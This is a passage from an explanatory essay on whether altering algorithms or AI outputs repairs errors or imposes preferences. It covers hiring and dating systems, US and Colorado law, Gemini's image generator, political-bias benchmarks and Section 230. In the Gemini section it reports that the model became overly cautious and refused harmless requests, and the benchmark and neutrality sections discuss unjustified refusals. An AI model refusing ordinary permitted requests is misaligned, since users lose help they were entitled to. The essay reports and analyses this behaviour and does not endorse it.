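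Their example for decision rules is a system that Austria's public employment service used to divide job-seekers by their prospects. It gave less help to people with more than a 66% chance of finding at least three months' work in the next seven months, and to people with less than a 25% chance of finding at least six months' work in the next two years. The service called the system objective. Sweden used similar predictions to give more help to those with the worst prospects. Two agencies could therefore agree on a person's chances and still treat that person in opposite ways.

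This last argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the change repairs an error. A biased record contains an error, as does a model that misses heart disease in women, but the Austrian rule may not. An agency that switches to the Swedish rule has changed its priorities, and it can defend that change without claiming to have corrected a mistake. Another case they cite falls between a repair and a change of priorities. Clinics often book two patients into one slot when one seems likely to miss the appointment, so people from groups with more missed appointments wait longer. Researchers found a scheduling rule that shortened the longest-waiting group's wait at a similar cost. When a change interferes so little with the original aim, it hardly matters whether we call it a repair.

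Weerts and colleagues accept that the boundary between repairing an error and preferring a group is partly artificial, since it depends on which picture of society is the baseline. They therefore want the law to place a positive duty on companies to prevent discrimination. A company would have to justify a target variable associated with a protected characteristic, take account of differences in accuracy between groups, and give reasons for its decision rule. This would help companies that now fear liability whether they act or not. But it would not settle which baseline a court should use, so a company could fulfil the duty and still be found to have gone too far.

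### Two dating apps

The dating app Coffee Meets Bagel, which Tene and Polonetsky call policy-neutral, tended to show users people of their own race even if they had ticked "no preference". The Dutch app Breeze was concerned about a similar problem in its own algorithm. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives opinions on equal treatment, whether it could adjust the algorithm so that users with dark skin or of non-Dutch origin appeared as often as everyone else. In 2023 the Institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and, as Weerts and colleagues report, that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

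It reasoned that the algorithm must not amplify users' preferences in a way that makes its estimate of a match less accurate for these groups. Such amplification happens easily. Suppose that users accept 10% of the profiles from one group and 9% from another, and that the app always shows the most likely match first. If the app relies heavily on origin, this one-point difference can put nearly everyone in the second group at the bottom of the list. They then receive few views, so the app learns little about which of them a particular user would like.

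Breeze's proposal went further than accuracy required. If users really accept one group's profiles slightly more often, showing both groups equally often departs slightly from the best prediction. The Institute still accepted the proposal, which is reasonable where the true difference is small and the app has exaggerated it. But a court applying the *Abrahamsson* standard to a hiring decision might have asked Breeze to show how much of the gap was error.

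People can only accept profiles they see, so a record of past matches partly reflects which profiles the app showed them. To test its belief about what users wanted, Coffee Meets Bagel could have shown a random mixture of profiles to some of the users who had ticked "no preference" and compared their responses. If they had accepted people of every race equally often, the old matching would have been a mistake, and changing it would have been a repair. If they had favoured their own race, the dispute about the app's aim would have remained. Both algorithms could accurately have been called policy-neutral, because nobody had edited either app's results to promote a view of society, but that would not have determined whether either was lawful.

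### The American retreat from disparate impact

The US federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability, the rule that makes companies look for unintended effects. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an order to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* (2026). Several agencies followed. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. The FTC maintained in its policy statement that it had never had the authority to bring them. It will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders, according to its press release.

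The order did not repeal any statute. As American Banker explained in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026), disparate impact remains in Title VII, and only Congress can remove it. The Supreme Court has recognised it under the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage lender may still face a claim. Consumer Finance Monitor noted that the FTC's policy does not override state law. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to get help from a federal agency, which matters because an applicant rarely sees other people's scores.

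Supporters of the retreat argue that a rule about results encourages employers to use quotas. The FTC argued that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently", so there is no limit to what a regulator could challenge. An employer with a good test may prefer to balance its numbers quietly rather than defend the test in court. Justice Antonin Scalia had raised a constitutional version of this worry in *Ricci*, writing that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

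But a rule against intentional discrimination does little for the patients whom the hospital software passed over. Apparently nobody intended the effect, and only a comparison of results revealed it. If the effects of a practice carry no legal risk, a company has less reason to make that comparison. The worry about quotas is a good argument for requiring evidence of an error before anyone changes a score, but a weaker argument for ceasing to compare results.

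### "Truthful outputs" and Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI. It required companies to take reasonable steps against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that treated such laws as requiring dishonesty. The order directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides "state laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws*. It gave Colorado as an example, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026).

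xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Colorado law on 9 April 2026, and the government moved to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) made two objections under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups, which the department said would force them to discriminate. It also exempted discrimination meant to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". In the government's view, the law thereby distorted what models produce, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI also complained that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive.

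The exemption is more open to objection than the duty to prevent unintended differences, because it allowed companies to prefer a group without showing any error. The 1991 act forbids this for employment tests. The duty is harder to judge without knowing how a company would meet it. A company might correct a biased record, which would make its results more accurate, or equalise selection rates where the groups really differ, which would make them less accurate.

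Colorado replaced the law before any court had to resolve this. The attorney general said he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed an act that repealed and replaced the old provisions, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It relies mainly on information:

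- Developers must tell the companies that use their software what it is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are.
- Companies must tell people that they use such software. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must explain in plain language what part it played.
- The person affected can ask to correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.
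- Existing discrimination law still applies. Courts divide the fault between developer and user, and a contract may not shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other.

The act does not cover advertising, search or content moderation, so it would not apply to most of the systems that Tene and Polonetsky discussed. Only the attorney general can enforce its new duties.

The FTC still objected, in a proposed policy statement released on 1 July 2026 and published in the Federal Register six days later as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with comments due by 31 July. The FTC argued that consumers reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy, and that a company may deceive them if it steers a system towards undisclosed ideological aims. According to the summary that Compliance Alliance reproduced in *Proposed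 Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which names Colorado's revised act, this applies even to a company that is trying to comply with a state law. The revised act does not require anyone to change a result, so the remaining pressure to do so presumably comes from liability for discrimination, which Colorado companies faced before either AI law.

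Companies could avoid the charge of deception by disclosing what they do. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes a prominent, persistent notice to users that the system puts another goal, such as compliance with state law, ahead of the accuracy they expect. This is close to Tene and Polonetsky's disclosure rule. They warned in 2017 that a service that secretly optimises its results for money could violate the FTC's standards. But the phrase "truthful outputs" suggests that an unaltered result is correct, whereas Tene and Polonetsky never assumed that such a result was just.

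Critics attacked that assumption. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the FTC falsely claims that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the technology law firm ZwillGen, argues that the proposal misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics knew of no state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying the FTC Act, which weakens the argument that federal law displaces Colorado's.

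Both sides describe something real. If a lender promises its best estimate of who will repay, and then secretly raises some people's scores to meet a target, it has misled the people who rely on the scores. But an estimate can be accurate about one thing and wrong about another, as the hospital software was about bills and illness. For finding sick patients, the altered version was the more truthful one. Whether a change suppresses accuracy or restores it depends on what the company says the score measures. The FTC's test would be workable if it asked for evidence on that point. As a presumption against any adjustment, it would leave repairs under the same suspicion as preferences. (Federal purchasing rules for language models pursue a similar idea of neutrality.)

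### Proving that a change is a repair

In either legal system, a company that wants to defend a change needs some evidence from outside the records, as in the choice between two targets. A difference between groups in the records is not enough, because a biased measure and a real inequality can produce the same figures.

If the call-centre firm suspects that its supervisors' ratings are unfair to women, it could have trained assessors grade transcripts of calls by 200 men and 200 women, with the names removed. Suppose the results are these:

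| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors rate the employee good | 60% | 45% |
| Assessors rate the employee good | 60% | 57% |

Supervisors give the same 200 women good ratings 12 percentage points less often than assessors do, and there is no such gap for men. That is substantial evidence of measurement bias, although the firm should check that the assessors have not missed something supervisors can see, such as how an employee treats colleagues. If they have not, retraining the model on the assessors' grades would be a repair. Raising women's scores further, until men and women get equal numbers of interviews, would not be a repair, because the remaining gap of three points may not be real. The margin of error for samples of this size is roughly ten points.

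The firm should also find out how the error arises. Perhaps supervisors mark down people who miss a late-afternoon meeting, and most of those people are mothers who work part-time. The firm can then correct the ratings of everyone whose hours keep them from the meeting, including men. A correction based on the cause of the error is easier to defend than one based on sex, and it helps the people the error harmed.

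Another check is to look at each group separately. Better ratings should improve the order among women, which a fixed bonus or a lower cut-off would leave unchanged. The new model should therefore be better than the old one at predicting, among women alone, whose customers do not have to call back. If it is not, the firm may only have moved women up. This check cannot detect the repair of an error that lowered every woman's rating equally, so in that case the evidence has to come from the comparison with the assessors.

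Timing also matters under *Ricci*. The firm has a stronger legal position if it tests the ratings and retrains the model before the next applicants apply than if it waits for a list of names and acts because it dislikes the result. It should keep the old and new versions, the assessors' results and a dated statement of its reasons. Colorado's new act will require companies to keep records for three years, and mentions documentation of mitigation changes among the records they may need. The firm's records should also show what it did about errors in the other direction. If the assessors had found that supervisors rated women too generously, a firm that was repairing its ratings would have corrected that too.

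## Applying the distinction to chatbots and image generators

The call-centre firm could check its correction by comparing the new model with the old one, and both with the assessors' grades. A company that builds a chatbot cannot check its answers to most disputed questions this way. Nobody can measure whether abortion should be legal, and the chatbot never had an original answer for an engineer to alter.

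### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a *large language model* (LLM), which developers build in stages. They first train a *base model* on a huge collection of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it. The program produces text by picking a likely next word, adding it and repeating the process. A base model therefore continues the text it is given and may not answer a question. After a question about abortion, it may produce a paragraph from a church newsletter, a law student's essay or more survey questions. Small changes in the wording before the question can change which of these is most likely.

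Later training teaches the model to answer. People or other models rate sample replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce the better-rated kinds more often. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one version of this step, in which the company writes down character traits for its chatbot, Claude, and rewards replies that fit them. One trait is to answer so that no one could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Finally, the developers write a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic has found that this prompt can substantially change Claude's replies.

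A common form of this training in effect multiplies the probability of each kind of reply by a factor that grows with its rating, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that, before this training, a model asked about a new tax favours it 60% of the time, opposes it 30% of the time and sets out both sides 10% of the time. If the factor is 20 for balanced replies and 1 for the others, the weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 2, and the probabilities become 21%, 10% and 69%. The chatbot's balance is therefore the result of heavy modification. But the original 60% was not neutral either, since it depended on who had written about taxes online and how the question was phrased.

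A chatbot that developers have deliberately trained to be balanced is policy-directed by the tests of editing and intention. Tene and Polonetsky reached a similar conclusion in 2017, arguing that people expect a chatbot to have an editorial point of view because it resembles a person. Microsoft's writers, for example, had its assistant Cortana answer questions about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump by saying that all politicians are heroes and villains. Another Microsoft bot, Tay, learned from users' messages, and the company withdrew it after users taught it to praise Hitler. Tay came closer than Cortana to reflecting its users without correction, and few people would want an assistant like that.

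Expectations of chatbots are more mixed now. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, which works only if they trust it to be objective. The same person may ask when a country introduced income tax, then want a considered view on whether the tax is fair. It therefore makes more sense to classify each behaviour separately, such as how a chatbot handles disputed questions, than to label the whole system.

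### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, people were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

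The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search and advertising businesses, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want players of only one ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said that anyone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have got one.

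He did not say what the tuning involved. Developers can retrain a model on different pictures, or they can have software add words, such as the name of an ethnic group, to the user's prompt before the model receives it. Google could easily have shown users any words it added, but the effects of retraining are harder to display.

A request for "someone walking a dog" doesn't specify the person's ethnicity, so an image generator that aims to draw what the prompt describes needs another basis for choosing it. A preference for variety can supplement the aim. Without one, the choice depends on the training pictures, and the generator may exaggerate their imbalances. If 70% of the dog-walkers in those pictures are white, a generator that always produces the most typical picture may draw a white person nearly every time.

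A request for German soldiers in 1943 leaves much less unspecified. Applying the same preference to that request overrode the aim, because the pictures no longer matched the user's description. The test of intention separates the two cases on different grounds. Google wanted varied dog-walkers but did not want Black Nazis, so the first result was policy and the second was an accident, even though the same adjustment may have produced both.

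Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He also defended showing a range of people when the prompt doesn't specify whom to show, which suggests that Google meant to narrow the rule rather than drop it. Allyn (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that "the bar is high for us". Google began to restore the generation of images of people in August 2024, with a newer model.

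### The order against "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures became an argument for regulation. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Without naming Gemini, it cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the pope. The order required federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

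The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Its director, Vought (2025), wrote that the purpose was to obtain reliable outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The first principle, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their responses to favour "ideological dogmas". The order had added "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as Harper (2026) recounts in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, but Vought's memorandum omits those words.

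Most of the memorandum concerns information. An agency must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which usually covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that needs more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can request the system prompts, especially any instructions for handling evidence that is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask which outputs the filters block, how the model performed in bias tests, and whether a reseller modified the model or anyone changed it to comply with a foreign government's rules. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

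Contracts must make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. An agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. The order also lets the agency charge the vendor for decommissioning the system, according to PolicyRisk's *White House Bans 'Woke AI' from Twisting Facts in Government Tools*. A vendor therefore risks more by refusing to correct a biased answer than by producing one. Lawyers writing for Mondaq called the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure.

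The memorandum exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It doesn't require agencies to apply the rules to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence. For image generators, the kind of product behind the best-known complaint, agencies need only use the documentation guidance "where practicable". The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

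### What "intentionally" and "readily accessible" mean

Under the neutrality principle, developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgements or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A developer can break this rule only by acting deliberately and leaving users without ready access to the judgement, regardless of the effect on users. This is close to a legal version of Tene and Polonetsky's distinction, combined with their rule that a company may steer results if it discloses that it is doing so.

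The US Department of Energy wrote a different test into its own contract clause. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, repeats the wording about intention among its definitions. But the clause itself says that a system must "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The two tests can give opposite answers about the same chatbot:

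| Source of a chatbot's slant | Sentence on intention in M-26-04 | Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, without anyone noticing | Allowed | Forbidden if systematic |
| Developer, who hides it | Forbidden | Forbidden if systematic |
| Developer, who tells users plainly | Allowed | Forbidden if systematic |
| User, who asks for a one-sided essay | Allowed | Allowed |

The sentence on intention has practical advantages. A vendor can comply without being perfectly neutral, and it does not break the rule because of a slant it had no reason to know about. The agency can still report the slant and ask for a correction. If the vendor then does nothing, it will find it hard to claim that the slant is unintentional.

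An agency will seldom be able to prove intent from outputs alone. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent. A company's instructions to the people who rate replies would be better evidence, but they are not among the four items that agencies must request.

The memorandum does not define "readily accessible" either. A label beside the answer would surely qualify and a published system prompt might, but a sentence deep in a technical report probably should not. Vendors also make their disclosures to the agency, whereas the exception refers to the end user. A member of the public who asks an agency's chatbot about immigration may never see the documents the vendor supplied, so the agency would have to publish them or link to them from the chatbot.

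It is also unclear what counts as an ideological judgement. One of Claude's traits is to acknowledge the importance of "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", which both traditionalists and progressives could call ideological. Anthropic has published the trait, so the exception might cover it, but the sentence before the exception requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whether or not the vendor discloses its judgements. An agency could rely on that sentence to reject a slant that the vendor had disclosed.

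Google's tuning would violate the rule on intention, for the dog-walkers as well as the soldiers, if variety counts as an ideological judgement and users could not readily learn about the tuning. A notice saying that Gemini varies people's ethnicity would satisfy this part of the rule in both cases. The soldiers would still be a problem under the truth-seeking principle if the user had asked for a historical picture, and that principle describes what was wrong with them much better than the rule on neutrality does.

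### The purchasing clause and its critics

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, spent much of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. In it, the agency asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, according to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban*. In a second draft, in June, the agency dropped the reference to effort and required the model to be neutral and truthful.

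Software companies replied that nobody could promise this. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the proposal "infeasible" because language models work with probabilities and "nonpartisan" is too vague to turn into a technical specification. A contractor that made a false promise might also face a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA not to treat ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data as violations.

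Many contractors also resell or host models that other companies built. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that they "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which runs such a platform, called it irrational to hold a provider responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves. This objection is strong against a rule on effects. A rule on intention would be easier for a reseller to meet, because the reseller could truthfully say that it had encoded nothing. But the agency would then have to get its evidence from a developer with which it has no contract.

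Civil-liberties groups were more worried about how officials would use the clause. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Request for Comment* (2026), a joint submission on the first draft, argued that ideological neutrality cannot be defined or measured in technical terms. It also said the draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming diversity, equity and inclusion as dogmas. In August the groups accepted that GSA had substantially improved the draft, but objected that the government could use its own benchmarks to test models against standards it had never defined. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined both submissions, warned that this would let an administration press developers to serve its political objectives.

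They had some reason for concern. In February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company asked the Pentagon not to use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He called Anthropic a "woke company". The dispute was not about slanted answers, so it is evidence of how loosely officials may use "woke" rather than of how they would apply the clause. The effects could also reach the public. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told NOTUS that developers who change a model for the government may not want to maintain a separate version for everyone else.

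The government argues partly as a customer that wants to trust the answers it pays for. Setting terms for its own purchases is different from telling companies what they may offer to others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) made the constitutional objection to that second kind of rule in its comments on the Federal Trade Commission's proposal about "truthful outputs". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, dismissed the contractors' complaints about vagueness and asked whether a chatbot would give the same information as a textbook. That question is reasonable for Vikings but less helpful for abortion, where a textbook's publisher also has to decide which arguments to include. Thayer conceded that officials need to do more work on how to enforce neutrality.

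GSA gave way on much of the wording. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data passes through it. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, as has the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. They have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs.

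The government may still run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choice, and may suspend the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor resolved the problem. GSA has made the contractor's duty easier to meet but has not addressed EPIC's main complaint, that nothing limits what officials may count as bias. A formal rulemaking with public comment is due to follow.

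The older wording also remains in force, because M-26-04 still requires agencies to write the principles into their contracts. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told its buyers that compliance was mandatory. He supplied three templates, one for choosing which disclosures to require, one for requesting them from vendors and one for writing the terms into a contract. Harper reports that each part of the Pentagon may adapt the language to the purchase and its level of risk. A vendor selling one chatbot to several agencies may therefore have to satisfy tests of effort, intention and effect at once.

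### How developers measure even-handedness

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. For the US border, a neutral question was what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly liberal version was why the country was paying for "racist border militarization", and the strongly conservative one described an invasion. ChatGPT should at most mirror the user's tone, and should give equally sound information for every version.

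A second model then graded the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side of a question that has several
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The worst-case scores of two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on emotional ones. Strongly liberal questions affected them more than strongly conservative ones.

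OpenAI had also written reference answers to illustrate its standard, and even these did not score zero. Under its rubric, neutrality is therefore a matter of degree.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate could be much higher in political conversations, because most people are asking about something else. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

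Anthropic's test, published the following month, compares replies to paired prompts. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from formal essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases.

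Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the test while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. But two competitors scored slightly higher than its own models, and it released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the work. It also checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5. The two agreed about individual pairs 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but not that the instructions describe neutrality.

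The graders disagreed about what counts as engaging with a request. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. This mattered most for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on the choice of grader. The comparison was also not quite equal because Anthropic tested its own models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that these prompts can affect the results.

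Both tests were mainly about American politics. Anthropic's test covered only single replies, so it would miss a chatbot that drifts towards the user's opinion over a long conversation. It also gave every pair the same weight. A model that treated 95 topics fairly and five badly could score 95%, even if those five were the ones dividing voters that year. Anthropic considered weighting topics by public concern but had no such weights, and choosing them would be another decision that the aim of neutrality does not settle.

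A harder problem arises when the evidence favours one side. Anthropic's graders look for similar depth and strength of evidence in both replies. If one prompt asks for the case that vaccines cause autism and the other for the case that they do not, a model cannot truthfully give equally strong evidence for both. It will score badly unless the graders make an exception or the test leaves out such topics. Somebody must therefore decide, before the test begins, which questions are open. The two federal principles conflict here too, because a truthful answer will disfavour a false viewpoint. The Energy Department's clause requires both accuracy and equal treatment of every "viewpoint", but sets no priority between them.

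Both tests measure what a model does, so neither can show whether a developer broke the rule on intention. A high score probably means that the developer worked hard on the model's political behaviour. Anthropic was still reporting results from a test of political bias and even-handedness for a new model in June 2026, and those results could help an agency apply the Energy Department's clause. But the agency would need to see the training instructions to enforce M-26-04's wording about intention.

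### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality, in the sense of not favouring some political views over others, is impossible. They reason that neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, which some political views reject, that a moderate position between left and right is also a position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. They add that developers train models on text and ratings from people who have political opinions, and that a model whose replies vary by chance could be balanced on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

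Not all these points are equally strong. A commitment to tolerance is a value, but Democrats and Republicans can both hold it, so it need not favour either party. The argument is more persuasive against Phillips-Brown's global neutrality than against a local claim, such as that a chatbot helps supporters of both parties equally well. Fisher and colleagues accept something similar. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways of approximating it:

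| Approximation | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | People may not learn things they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | Stating the current school budget can look like approval of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
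| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the reply as biased | A labelled bias can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It cannot adapt to a user who wants personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own leaning | It may strengthen that leaning |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's overall leanings | The leanings remain |
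| Diversity | People can choose among systems with different leanings | They may get contradictory or false information |

These approximations conflict with one another and with the companies' tests, so two developers could both call their chatbots neutral and mean nearly opposite things. OpenAI and Anthropic both count unjustified refusals against a model, while Fisher and colleagues consider refusal one of the fairer options. Reflective neutrality means adopting the user's slant, but OpenAI penalises a model for amplifying the user's position. The exception in M-26-04 for "readily accessible" judgements is a form of transparency, while the Energy Department's clause comes closer to uniform neutrality.

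Fisher and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 on several kinds of question, after deciding which sort of reply each kind deserved. They wanted several viewpoints in replies about political opinions, and GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time. R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its replies, and Llama in about 8%. They wanted direct answers to questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights, but Claude presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time.

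These figures depend on which questions the researchers consider open, a choice they call subjective. Someone who thinks governments may reasonably disagree about a right to paid holidays, which the declaration includes, might prefer Claude's reply. The grades also need caution because GPT-4o classified the replies, including its own, and the researchers checked only 15 replies from each set of questions, with 75% agreement. Still, the results show that a model can be too balanced as well as too partisan, which a test that rewards only symmetry would miss.

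Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for system transparency. It would break down a model's leanings by subject, such as economic and social policy, and describe possible sources of bias in the training data and among the people who rated its replies. Different countries would need different labels, because a view that is moderate in one may be radical in another. They leave open who should design the label. A government label would face the same suspicion as GSA's tests, and a company would have a conflict of interest in describing its own product.

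A buyer that wants an enforceable promise can ask for something narrower than neutrality. An agency could name the topics and the opposing positions in the contract, say which facts it regards as settled, and agree with the vendor on grading instructions. It could keep the exact prompts secret before the test, so that the vendor cannot train the model to pass them, and disclose them afterward so that the vendor can challenge the result. The number of prompts affects how precisely the test measures compliance. With 200 independent pairs, each graded pass or fail, the margin of error around a score of 95% is about three percentage points, so a vendor that promised 95% and scored 93% would not clearly have broken its promise.

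## How courts treat a platform's claim that its algorithm is neutral

Social media companies have claimed in court that their algorithms are neutral when sued by people who blame a recommendation for a death or an injury. American judges have had to decide whether a platform is liable for what it recommends, and whether a ranking is the platform's own speech, which the First Amendment protects from the government. Calling its algorithm neutral tends to strengthen a company's case on liability and weaken its case on speech.

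### Section 230 and "neutral tools"

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person harmed by a post can therefore usually sue its author but not the site that carried it.

Section 230 does not require platforms to be neutral to qualify for its protection, though politicians often claim that it does. Congress was reacting to a 1995 decision in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that moderated posts faced a greater risk of liability than one that removed nothing, and Section 230 ended that disadvantage.

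Courts introduced the question of neutrality because Section 230 protects a site from liability only for information that someone else provides. A site that helps to create unlawful material can be liable for it. In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a site that matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to choose which listings to show them. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for these questions or for the search system that used the answers, both of which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. Section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in an open comments box.

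A site loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct", in a sentence from *Roommates.com* that one of the judges quotes in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). An ordinary search engine does not do this, even if somebody uses it to look for a white flatmate, because it is a neutral tool that works the same way for any search. (Four years later the court decided that housing law did not cover the choice of a flatmate, so Roommates.com won anyway.)

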